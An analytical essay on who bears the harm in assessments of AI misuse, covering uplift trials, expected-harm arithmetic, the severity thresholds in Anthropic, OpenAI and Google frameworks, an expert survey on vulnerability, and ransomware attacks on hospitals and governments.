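# Who Bears the Risk in Assessments of AI Misuse and Catastrophe

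## What a misuse risk assessment measures and what a distributional one adds

A misuse risk assessment is a study of how much an AI model could help someone do serious harm on purpose. These assessments are carried out by government institutes, independent evaluators and the companies that build frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose systems. Most of the work concerns biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and some concerns manipulation. The assessors want to know whether a model makes a catastrophe more likely or larger, and they usually measure its size in total deaths or dollars.

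A distributional analysis shows total harms and benefits and how they are divided among groups, such as countries, income classes, age bands, or firms with and without a security team. Disaster planners and health economists already do this kind of analysis. What it would add to an assessment of AI misuse depends on how those assessments ordinarily work.

### From threat model to remaining risk

A misuse risk assessment starts with a threat model, which describes who could use an AI system to cause harm, how, and with what result. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, sets out the procedure for cyberattacks. A team begins with the worst outcomes it can foresee, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and looks at precedents like the NotPetya malware.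 It then writes scenarios that name the attacker, the weakness exploited, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. Finally, it looks for the stages where attackers tend to get stuck and where help from a model would matter most. The biological threat model in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is simpler. Individuals or small groups sometimes attempt mass murder, and a capable model could raise novices among them to the level of experts.

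The assessment next tests what the model can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three methods: automated question sets, expert red-teaming (specialists try to extract dangerous help from the model) and trials with human subjects. One automated set has 322 questions by PhD-level virologists on the know-how needed to run a virology laboratory. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest model in February, scored 48% on this test, compared with 22% for human experts. Automated sets are cheap and repeatable, but they capture little of the back-and-forth of a real project.

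Human trials measure uplift, which is how much more able a person is to cause harm with an AI model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a design in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and evaluators compare their success rates. Anthropic ran a written version, giving participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, the test groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25%. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times, and the group with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the level that would call for stronger protections. Opus 4 fell below that level, and every participant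 who used it still had critical failures, but Anthropic applied the protections anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them.

Human uplift trials are slow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that a large one can take months, while models advance week to week. It proposes forecasting uplift from benchmark scores and using human trials only for spot checks. Anthropic did not repeat its trial for Opus 4.6.

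The assessors then examine safeguards. Most are upstream measures, which a developer applies to the model or its users before an attack. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that read conversations live and block dangerous answers. It also vets users who need exemptions, guards the model's files against theft, and pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a new general method of getting around the classifiers. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), developers typically combine several such safeguards and then test whether the combination reduces risk as intended.

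A misuse risk assessment ends with a judgement of the risk that remains. Anthropic judges both marginal risk, which is what its models add to the risk that other developers' models already pose, and absolute risk, which is the level the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that absolute risk can climb across the industry while each company reports a small margin over its rivals. In February Anthropic rated its contribution to the risk from known biological and chemical weapons "very low but not negligible". By August the rating was "low", according to a Benzinga story carried by Webull. In the August report Anthropic also disclosed a failure of its safeguards, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*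 (2026), but it found no evidence of misuse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought it odd that the August report still left cyberattacks out of its core threat models.

Almost all of this effort goes into studying the attacker and the model. Victims are considered only in the estimate of severity, which the February report covers briefly. To show how bad a biological attack could be, Anthropic cites figures for COVID-19: trillions of dollars in lost output, 7 to 13 million excess deaths, and about $16 trillion in harm to the United States. Each figure is a total for the world or for one large country.

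### Expected harm and what the sum leaves out

Behind the verbal ratings lies a simple piece of arithmetic. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the harm, added over all events considered:

H = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + p₃S₃ + …

Here p is the probability of an event and S is its severity. A model can raise H by making an attack more likely or more severe, and the model's marginal contribution is H with the model minus H without it. Anthropic uses the same definition to choose which threat models to prioritize, though it says it only sometimes uses rough numbers and otherwise reasons informally.

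Two hypothetical pathogen releases each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, and each would kill 10,000 people. Both would occur in a country with a rich region of 80 million people and a poor region of 20 million.

| | Even event | Uneven event |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the rich region | 8,000 | 500 |
| Deaths in the poor region | 2,000 | 9,500 |
| Total deaths | 10,000 | 10,000 |
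| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of dying if it happens, rich region | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| Chance of dying if it happens, poor region | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 2,100 |

The two events contribute the same amount to the sum, but in the uneven event a person in the poor region is 76 times as likely to die as a person in the rich one. A distributional analysis keeps that information by splitting each severity into the harm to each group before adding up. It gives a separate expected harm for each region, and the total stays the same.

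The regional split of expected deaths matters even to someone who cares only about the total and not about equality. Suppose a government can afford one downstream measure, a protection applied in society, such as a stockpile of masks, and that the stockpile would halve deaths in whichever region receives it. It would save 4 expected lives a year in the rich region or 1 in the poor region against the even event, and 0.25 or 4.75 against the uneven event. An upstream measure that halves the probability of a release would save 5 in either case. So an assessor needs only the totals to decide whether to block dangerous requests, but needs the split to decide where to place masks or hospital beds.

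### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers typically distinguish three factors to explain why the same kind of event kills few people in one place and many in another. The hazard is the harmful event or process itself. Exposure is the people, systems or property it would reach. Vulnerability is how much a person, system or country loses once the hazard reaches them. In the simplest version, a group's loss from a given hazard is the number of people exposed multiplied by the average loss per exposed person.

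For a biological attack, the hazard is the release of a pathogen that spreads through the air. Exposure is the chance that a person catches it, which is higher for people who live in crowded housing or can't work from home. Vulnerability is the chance that an infected person dies, which depends on age, existing illness, and whether the nearest hospital has oxygen. The 9,500 deaths in the poor region could come from 1.9 million infections of which 0.5% are fatal, or from 950,000 infections of which 1% are fatal. The first case calls mainly for preventing infections, and the second for better treatment.

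Similarly, in a cyber example, the hazard could be a malicious program that spreads through a flaw in popular accounting software and erases every disk it finds. The exposed firms are those that run the software and have not installed the fix. Among them, a firm with recent offline backups loses a day's work, while a firm without backups loses its records permanently. Resilience, the ability to limit a loss and recover from it, accounts for much of the difference between the two firms. Security engineers call the flaw in the software a "vulnerability", but here that word keeps its disaster-research sense.

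Writers on AI risk tend to divide risk differently. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats a model with dangerous capabilities as the hazard, the release of a weapon as the event, and "mass injury and loss of lives" as the consequence. This suits a company, since the capability is the part it can test and control. But the consequence term combines exposure and vulnerability, where most of the inequality between victims arises.

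### Who is attacked, who suffers, who has protection, who gains

"Who bears the risk?" can mean at least four things, and people who discuss AI misuse often switch between these meanings. Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a company that runs payrolls for other firms.

- Who is attacked? The payroll company.
- Who suffers? The company loses money, but so do the employees of its clients, some of them perhaps in other countries, who miss a month's wages. Those without savings suffer most.
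- Who has protection? Client firms with a second payroll system, and employees whose bank will cover the gap.
- Who gains from the technology? Whoever uses the same AI model for work or research, and the shareholders of the company that sells it. They may overlap very little with the unpaid employees.

An assessment can answer the first question carefully without addressing the second. Ziosi and colleagues sketch a cyber threat model in which criminals use AI to send ransomware to small and medium-sized businesses. They identify the targets and count their financial losses, but leave out the businesses' customers and staff. Chin has a category for harm that spills over onto third parties, but classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as having "internalized" reach, meaning that the consequences stay mostly with those directly involved. That is hard to accept for a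 pathogen, because people who catch it from a stranger had no part in the activity that released it.

Differences in how well targets are protected also make test results easy to misread. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several companies define their cyber thresholds by a model's ability to break into well-defended systems. A model that passes such a test endangers poorly defended systems too, but one that fails may still be able to break into a small-town water utility with ten-year-old software.

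On the fourth question, *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) criticizes discussion of advanced AI for often treating its social impact as the same across populations. The paper is about economic exclusion in the Global South and does not discuss misuse, but one of its points applies here. Elites in poor countries may share fully in the gains while poorer people in the same countries do not, so a comparison of national averages can miss the division that matters. Companies usually state benefits as totals, as they do harms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, aims for the benefits of the company's models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". But the people who gain first from the most sensitive uses are a small and particular group. In February, the two most notable exemptions from Anthropic's biological filters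 covered up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company and a product for holders of US security clearances. There are good security reasons for limiting access, and medicines that come out of such work may reach many other people.

These questions already arise in risk management. Ziosi and colleagues point to an international standard for AI risk under which organisations should identify affected communities as well as customers and regulators. They also find that methods for involving those communities remain limited or little used.

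### Why the division of harm might matter morally

For a utilitarian, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, and how that well-being is distributed has no importance of its own. Inequality still matters indirectly. Losing $1,000 does more damage to a poor household than to a rich one, so a utilitarian, who counts losses of well-being, will often set different priorities from someone who adds up dollars. Inequality makes less difference when the losses are deaths. If each death is an equal loss of well-being, the even event and the uneven event are equally bad.

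Prioritarians disagree because they hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, even when benefits are measured in well-being. They would use an equity weight, a number that makes a loss count for more when a worse-off person suffers it. Egalitarians think it is bad in itself that some people fare worse than others. Critics often reply that harming the better off could close the gap without helping anybody, and most egalitarians answer that equality is one value among several. Both groups would judge the uneven event worse because it falls on people who were already poorer.

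Another objection, largely separate from the pattern of losses, is that developers impose risk on some people for the sake of others. A surgery patient accepts a risk in exchange for a benefit, but a person who has never used an AI model, and who catches a pathogen built with the help of one, neither accepted the risk nor received a benefit in exchange. On this view, a large total benefit does not by itself make imposing that risk acceptable. But ordinary life is full of such impositions, such as aircraft flying over people who never fly, and requiring everyone's consent would forbid nearly everything. The objection therefore better supports limiting the risk to any one person, or giving those at risk some share in the benefits, than prohibiting the activity altogether.

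If an event would kill everyone, no group fares better than another, no stockpile in one country changes the result, and a table of deaths by region adds nothing to the total. People would still have differed in benefit and consent, because some would have profited from the technology beforehand and a few would have made the decisions, while most would have had no say. In a smaller catastrophe, who dies and who recovers could also differ widely. Chin's example of a catastrophic risk is one with several million fatalities, which would leave more than 99% of humanity alive.

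## How company frameworks, laws and an expert survey describe who is harmed

The largest AI developers publish frameworks, documents in which a company lists the dangers it tests for and the safeguards it will apply once a model becomes dangerous enough. Each company has to decide how bad an outcome must be to count as severe. Some companies and legislators use a severity threshold, a number of deaths or a sum of money above which they treat a harm as severe or catastrophic. OpenAI uses two thresholds, whose money figures differ by a factor of at least 200. None of four current documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mentions the income, age or language of possible victims, or describes any group as especially vulnerable.

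### Four definitions of severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the higher of the two thresholds. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm and OpenAI can measure it. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three capabilities currently meet these conditions: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI describes what a model must be able to do to reach a "High" or "Critical" level. A High model needs effective safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

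Whether "feasible measures" exist to remedy a harm depends on who the victims are and where they are, though OpenAI doesn't discuss this. For example, a hospital chain that pays a recovery firm to stand by can undo an attack that a district hospital can't.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets the lower bar at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI now uses both bars, because the new document did not replace the older framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in its announcement as still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

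The two lower numbers follow California's law, SB 53. In policy proposals from June, Anthropic (2026) recommends that governments define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, and paraphrases the test as "significant death, injury, or damage", so injuries count as well as deaths. The EU's AI Act, which the Code of Practice helps companies obey, defines systemic risk without numbers, as a significant impact on the EU market arising from a model's reach or from its negative effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That definition is limited to impact on the EU market, while OpenAI states the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion without a geographical limit.

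The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 sets no numerical threshold of its own for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in its "plain meaning", for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic addresses SB 53's thresholds in separate compliance documents. The closest the policy comes to a measure of scale is a footnote that compares the potential consequences of new biological weapons with those of COVID-19. The collapse of one small country's government or banks would hardly destabilize global systems, so on a plain reading it would fall outside the policy's main concern.

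Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) grades harm as "significant" or "severe" but defines neither term, even in its glossary. Google describes the severe grade for cyberattacks as the point where a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", without saying how large that scale is. A reader couldn't tell from this whether a month without banking in one African country would be significant, severe or neither.

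One passage in Google's document does rest on an assumption about victims. Google recommends a middling level of security for a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks. A thief who copied the model could remove its safeguards, but Google reasons that automated cyber-defence and social adaptation could soften the effects, so stronger protection would probably hold back innovation too much. An estimate of how well "society" adapts averages over organisations that adapt at very different speeds. Google's reasoning may be right for a bank that buys new defensive tools within weeks, but it is less convincing for a municipal water office that gets them years later.

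| Document | What counts as severe | Unit counted | How countries appear | Income, age, language or vulnerable groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | The most severe potential harms, in their plain meaning | None | As regulators and possible attackers | No mention |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | People, dollars | The US government as adviser and partner | No mention |
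| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage or losses in one incident | Deaths, dollars | US and EU authorities as regulators and advisers | No mention |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 | No definition | None | As recipients of information and possible attackers | No mention |

### What the money thresholds mean in small economies

Both of OpenAI's money thresholds are fixed sums, regardless of who suffers the loss. The same loss would be a much larger share of Liberia's economy than of Costa Rica's, although each country has between five and six million people. Costa Rica's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, is about $100 billion. Liberia, a low-income country, has a GDP of about $5 billion, and the United States has one of about $30 trillion. These figures are rough, but the gaps between them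 are so wide that more precise figures would not change the argument.

If a harm reduces a country's output by a share *s* for *t* years, the loss is *s* × *t* × GDP. The loss stays below a threshold *B* as long as

*s* × *t* < *B* ÷ GDP

For Liberia and the $1 billion threshold, the right-hand side is 0.2. A 10% fall in output would have to last two years to reach the threshold, and a complete halt in output would have to last 73 days. The table below shows the same calculation for all three countries. It uses $200 billion for the higher threshold, the smallest amount that fits the phrase "hundreds of billions".

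| | United States | Costa Rica | Liberia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, in round figures | $30 trillion | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Complete standstill that costs $1 billion | 18 minutes | under 4 days | 73 days |
| Complete standstill that costs $200 billion | 2.4 days | 2 years | 40 years |

Suppose an attacker used an AI model to destroy Liberia's tax, customs and banking records, and output fell by half for four months. This would be a national disaster for the people living there, but the loss would be about $830 million, which is below both thresholds. If output stayed at half its old level for five years, the loss would be $12.5 billion, which is well above the lower threshold but only a sixteenth of the higher one.

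At the higher bar of $200 billion, even Costa Rica's output could halve for three years, a loss of $150 billion, without the harm counting as severe on economic grounds. Counting physical destruction as well as lost output could take Costa Rica past the bar. If a country's buildings, roads and machines are worth three times its annual output, an assumption made here for illustration, losing all of them would cost Costa Rica $300 billion and Liberia $15 billion. Economic harm confined to Liberia could not realistically reach $200 billion, because the country's output and assets are worth too little.

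The lower threshold works much better. It covers most long crises in a country of Liberia's size, and misses mainly short ones and those limited to one industry or region. It can still miss the ruin of a very small country. Several Pacific island states produce less than $1 billion a year, so any of them could lose a whole year's output without reaching the threshold.

Two details of the lower bar's wording may also matter. OpenAI counts "property damages or losses", and it is unclear how far that covers lost wages. If it covers only property, people who own little will add little to the total, even when they lose their livelihoods. The bar also refers to a "single incident". If a gang used a model to break into 400 clinics and town halls one after another, and each lost $5 million, the total loss would be $2 billion. Whether that counts as one incident or 400 depends on how an incident is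 defined. Poor organisations tend to have less to lose in any one attack, so a rule applied to each incident separately is more likely to miss them.

### Counting deaths

An event needs to pass only one of the two thresholds. The death threshold, more than 50 people killed, counts every life equally, whether the victims are in Monrovia or San Francisco and whatever they earn. This corrects much of the bias in the money test. An attack that shut down Liberia's power and hospitals for two months would probably kill more than 50 people, so it would count under the *Frontier Governance Framework* even though the financial loss would be too small to pass the money test.

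It would be harder to show that an attack on tax and banking records had killed that many people. Some people would die because a clinic couldn't pay for drugs or a family couldn't pay for food, but such deaths come slowly and have several causes. Under OpenAI's definition, the model must "materially contribute" to deaths that arise from one incident. Deaths from a bomb or a poison would meet that condition more clearly than deaths from an economic collapse.

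A count of deaths also does not reflect the size of the affected population. Tuvalu has roughly 10,000 people. If 1,900 of them died, the country would lose nearly a fifth of its population, but the toll would still fall short of "thousands". The same proportion of Americans would be more than 60 million people. People who think each death is equally bad wherever it happens can accept this, but those who also care about the survival of a nation, its language and its institutions will find the count incomplete.

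### Whether thresholds need to measure welfare

A company could fairly answer that a threshold is meant to trigger safeguards, and that nobody at OpenAI has to believe that a loss of $190 billion is tolerable or that an American dollar matters as much as a Liberian one. The footnote that defines severe harm supports this reading. In it, OpenAI explains that its safety work also covers many harms below the threshold, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. This reading also explains why a loss of $50 billion counts as severe in one of OpenAI's documents but not in the other. The two thresholds would contradict each other if they measured how bad a harm is, but not if they are administrative lines drawn for different purposes.

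In practice, the choice of number may matter less than it seems, because upstream measures protect everyone at once. A model that could help a novice make a contagious pathogen threatens rich and poor countries alike, so it would exceed any of these thresholds, and the resulting filters would also protect Liberians.

For this answer to work in every case, any capability that could ruin a poor country must also be able to do enormous damage somewhere rich. That is plausible for pathogens but less certain for cyberattacks, where the targets are unequally defended. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers:

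- At tier 1, a model may give material technical help to active operations that use known methods of attack.
- At tier 2, it removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by finding and exploiting useful flaws.
- At tier 3, it can break into many hardened critical systems without human help.

Known methods are enough to break into an office that hasn't installed updates for five years, so much of the danger to victims like that could appear at tier 1. OpenAI does give the ability to increase the volume of existing attacks as an example of tier 2, so a model that mass-produced simple break-ins might well be placed there. But for most of the scale, a model moves up by succeeding against better defences, and the earlier point about tests on well-defended systems also applies here.

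Besides triggering safeguards, severity definitions help determine which incidents are reported. Anthropic's June proposals would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days. Some incidents count whatever their size, such as the theft of a model's weights (the files that make it work) or a loss of control that injures someone. Harm from deliberate misuse counts only if a catastrophic risk has materialized. If California's thresholds were applied, a criminal misuse of a model that cost Liberia $700 million but killed or seriously injured few people would not qualify on that ground. A government trying to learn where AI misuse does the most damage would therefore miss some of the cases it most needed to know about.

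Another is the decision to release a model despite the remaining danger. When OpenAI judges whether to accept the risk remaining after safeguards, it considers "the scale and probability of harm". Anthropic requires its risk reports to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Both judgements weigh harms against something else, so it matters how the assessors measure the harms. Anthropic could improve its measure without changing its rules by adding a page on which countries and groups would suffer most, because a risk report must already include "any other considerations material to our risk analysis".

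A legislature could address the problem with a fixed dollar threshold by adding a relative one, such as also counting a loss as catastrophic if it exceeds 5% of the affected country's GDP. Liberia's threshold would fall to $250 million, while Costa Rica's would stay at $1 billion because 5% of its GDP is $5 billion. The change would affect which incidents a company had to report, but it would do little for safeguards on pathogens, which would exist anyway. It would also be awkward for developers, who would need to watch for much smaller events and often can't foresee which country an attacker will choose.

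### Support for operators that cannot defend themselves

*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals from June, is a partial exception to the general lack of discussion of victims. The first half sets out duties for developers, including testing, outside evaluation and regular reports. The second half is about resilience, which Anthropic argues governments need to invest in because an attacker might get help from any source, including a developer outside the rules, and because stockpiles and surveillance systems take years to build.

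For one of its cyber measures, Anthropic asks governments to pay for help to operators of critical infrastructure that lack the resources to defend themselves, such as water and wastewater utilities, municipal governments, school districts, regional hospitals and rural electric cooperatives. Engineers would work at these organisations, and several operators in a region could share a security centre. The work would start with the dull but effective tasks of listing the operator's equipment, installing updates promptly, and cutting the connections that let outsiders reach industrial controls over the internet.

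Other proposals would help the same operators. Anthropic wants a government reserve of specialised hardware for power grids and water systems, because replacements can take a long time to arrive after a destructive attack. It also wants a funded programme to replace outdated systems, "prioritized by exposure and consequence", which is close to how disaster planners set priorities. It favours binding deadlines for installing security updates, adjusted to what each sector can manage. A deadline without funding could merely burden a rural utility with one technician, so whether the deadlines work depends partly on the support programme.

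Simple precautions at a badly defended utility probably prevent more damage per dollar than a tenth layer of security at a large bank, so a planner who cared only about reducing total damage would also support them. Anthropic selects operators by their lack of resources, without considering who their customers are. A cooperative serving wealthy holiday homes and one serving a poor farming county would both qualify, and the document has no rule for choosing between them if there were money for only one.

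Anthropic wrote the document primarily for the US federal government, though it invites other countries to adapt the ideas to their own capacity and authority. It recommends monitoring for new pathogens and stockpiling respirators for essential workers at both the national and international levels, but the cyber section doesn't propose sending engineers to utilities in countries that couldn't pay for them. Foreign users would benefit from one cyber item, funding to secure open-source software, because the corrected versions are free to install, but only if they have someone available to install them.

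### How 272 experts rated vulnerability

Companies write frameworks to govern their models, so it isn't surprising that victims get little space in them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a survey that asked experts who is vulnerable. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three.

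The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over five years and rated in detail only those they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. They did this once on the assumption that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once on the assumption that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues described each level for ten kinds of harm, from deaths to loss of privacy. For three of those kinds, the top levels looked like this:

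| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Collapse across a region or a nation |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Collapse across several countries |

Even the total collapse of one nation's infrastructure is therefore rated severe at most. Losing Liberia's entire annual output, $5 billion, would be a severe financial loss, and so would a $100 million loss at a single American company. A loss of $50 billion, half of Costa Rica's annual output, has no level because the scale jumps from $10 billion to $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They raised the threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial with six experts,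 because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. The levels also differ by type of harm. For privacy, a "total surveillance state" is catastrophic, apparently even if there is only one.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things carry on as they are. They gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance, or 12% with pragmatic mitigations. These figures average the opinions of people who study AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The figures are therefore better evidence of which risks this group fears most than of how likely a catastrophe is.

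The study includes inequality among its 24 risks. The experts gave an 18% chance of catastrophe to the concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits. Another risk combines inequality with worse employment, and its chance of catastrophe was still 11% with mitigations. Unequal treatment is also one of the ten kinds of harm, and at the severe level it means "apartheid-like conditions". The experts did not rate how unequally the harm from the other risks would be distributed.

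The vulnerability ratings come closer to answering that question. Experts scored seven types of actor from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). AI users and "affected stakeholders", meaning people and organisations affected by AI without necessarily using it, had median scores of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Developers usually scored 3 or 4, and companies that supply computing power and data mostly scored 2. Agreement was strongest at the top of the scale, with the panel reaching consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

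"Affected stakeholders" is a very broad category, however. It includes both a pension fund in Zurich and a street trader in Monrovia, so a high score for the category applies equally to both. One expert made a similar complaint. A bank that uses biased AI is vulnerable, the expert wrote, but the person it refuses a loan is more vulnerable, and the list of actors had no proper place for that person.

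The definition of vulnerability causes another difficulty. Saeri and colleagues define it as exposure combined with sensitivity, where exposure is how far an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. This suits risks such as bad automated advice better than deliberate attacks, because a farmer with no phone can catch a pathogen that somebody designed with AI. An expert who followed the definition closely might give that farmer a low exposure score because the farmer gets nothing from the technology.

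The experts also rated 14 sectors of the economy, and found information, finance and national security the most vulnerable overall. Health care scored 4 on several risks, including loss of privacy and unsafe reliance on AI. Sectors that use less AI, such as hotels and restaurants, or farming and manufacturing, scored 2 or 3. The sectors come from a North American classification, which Saeri and colleagues simplified to keep the survey manageable. As a result, utilities, including the rural water utilities that Anthropic wants to support, share a sector with shops and transport firms. Agriculture, the main source of work in many low-income countries, shares one with mining, construction and factories, and that sector's low score partly reflects how little AI it uses.

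The survey did not have experts compare countries, or richer people with poorer ones. It covered the vulnerability of seven types of actor to 24 risks, which makes 168 ratings, and splitting affected stakeholders into a richer and a poorer group would have added only 24 more. Finding experts with relevant experience would have been harder. Of the 211 experts whose region the study records, 167 were from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Few of them are likely to have worked in a hospital in Liberia, for example, though they could make informed guesses about one.

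Responsibility scores showed almost the reverse pattern. For most risks, the experts gave 4 or 5 to general-purpose AI developers and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. Affected stakeholders mostly scored 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues compare this with aviation and medicines, where the public also bears the danger while manufacturers and regulators have the duty to prevent it. Mandatory standards and legal liability give those manufacturers and regulators a reason to act, but Saeri and colleagues find that the equivalents for AI are "nascent or absent". They add that most current legislation applies within individual countries, while cyberattacks and weapons cross borders. Unlike an American, a Liberian who loses money in an AI-assisted attack can't vote for the legislators who regulate the developer.

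## Ransomware attacks on hospitals and public services

Expert ratings of vulnerability are informed guesses, but researchers can count some of the losses from cyberattacks that have shut down hospitals and ministries. Most of these records concern ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. No investigator has reported that AI played a part in the attacks on England's health service in 2017, Costa Rica's government in 2022 or a London laboratory company in 2024, but these attacks are still evidence about vulnerability.

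### WannaCry in England, 2017

On Friday 12 May 2017 WannaCry, a program that copied itself between Windows computers, hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service, though nobody had aimed it at the service, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Staff at 34 trusts couldn't use infected devices. The other 46 reported disruption, often because they had switched off email and other systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. On Friday evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped it from locking more devices. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere, and two were still doing so the following Tuesday.

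NHS England, which oversees the service, counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at more than 19,000. Across the service, at least 139 of the cancellations affected patients urgently referred for possible cancer. NHS England did not collect figures for family doctors' appointments or diverted ambulances. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records to compare infected trusts with the rest. Infected trusts admitted 6% fewer patients in the week of the attack and cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments.

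The health department put the cost of WannaCry at £92 million, with £19 million in lost output and £73 million, nearly four-fifths of the total, in IT work (Digital Health, 2018). Ghafur and colleagues valued the hospital care lost at infected trusts at only £5.9 million. The department had assumed that the attack disrupted 1% of all NHS services, including family doctors, while Ghafur and colleagues measured the drop in hospital activity. Neither estimate includes patients' pain or the wages lost by people who took time off work for operations that were cancelled.

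Ghafur and colleagues found no rise in deaths, but they counted only deaths in emergency departments, of which there were about 310 across England that week. Their margin of error runs from 48 fewer deaths than usual to 27 more. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* links the attack to a higher mortality index in 2017, a measure of hospital deaths that allows for differences between patients. This is weak evidence that one week of disruption caused deaths, since hospitals with poorly maintained computers may have other problems. The same study found more safety incidents where the population was more deprived, but the association had been about as strong in 2015, so it doesn't show that WannaCry hit poorer patients harder.

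Of the 34 locked-out trusts, 29 were in the north of England or in the Midlands and East. NHS England attributes this to timing, because WannaCry reached those regions early in the day, before the kill switch was activated. The north is poorer than the south-east, so a table of harm by region could be misread as evidence that poverty was the cause. Poor maintenance was common everywhere. Inspectors had checked 88 trusts' cybersecurity before the attack, and none had passed.

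### Costa Rica, 2022

In April 2022 a criminal gang called Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded $10 million, and later $20 million. The government refused to pay. Officials shut down the systems for collecting taxes and clearing customs, and importers and exporters had to use paper and email for about two months. Business groups' early estimates of the losses were tens of millions of dollars a day, so the total could have been above or below OpenAI's $1 billion threshold.

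The ministry also paid much of the public sector. With its payroll system down, it used earlier payment records, and thousands of teachers were underpaid or not paid at all. Teachers without savings would have suffered most, but national loss figures don't show how the harm differed from one teacher to another.

On 31 May a second gang, Hive, attacked Costa Rica's social security fund, which runs the country's public hospitals and clinics. Staff switched off the national digital health record and went back to paper. Patients missed tens of thousands of appointments over the following weeks. Wealthier patients could pay to see a private doctor, but most poorer patients could not.

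Researchers have written far less about the medical harm in Costa Rica than about the harm in England or the United States. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of attacks on health care in 13 countries, which did not include Costa Rica or any low-income country. The review included only papers in English, which probably explains part of the gap.

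### Synnovis in London, 2024

On 3 June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a contractor that tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London, and stopped most of that work. Doctors can't safely perform many operations without a quick blood match. In the second week alone, the two worst-hit hospital trusts postponed 320 planned procedures and 1,294 outpatient appointments, including 111 cancer treatments, and 46 organs that they could not use went to other trusts, according to Digital Health's *Thousands of appointments postponed since Synnovis cyber attack* (2024).

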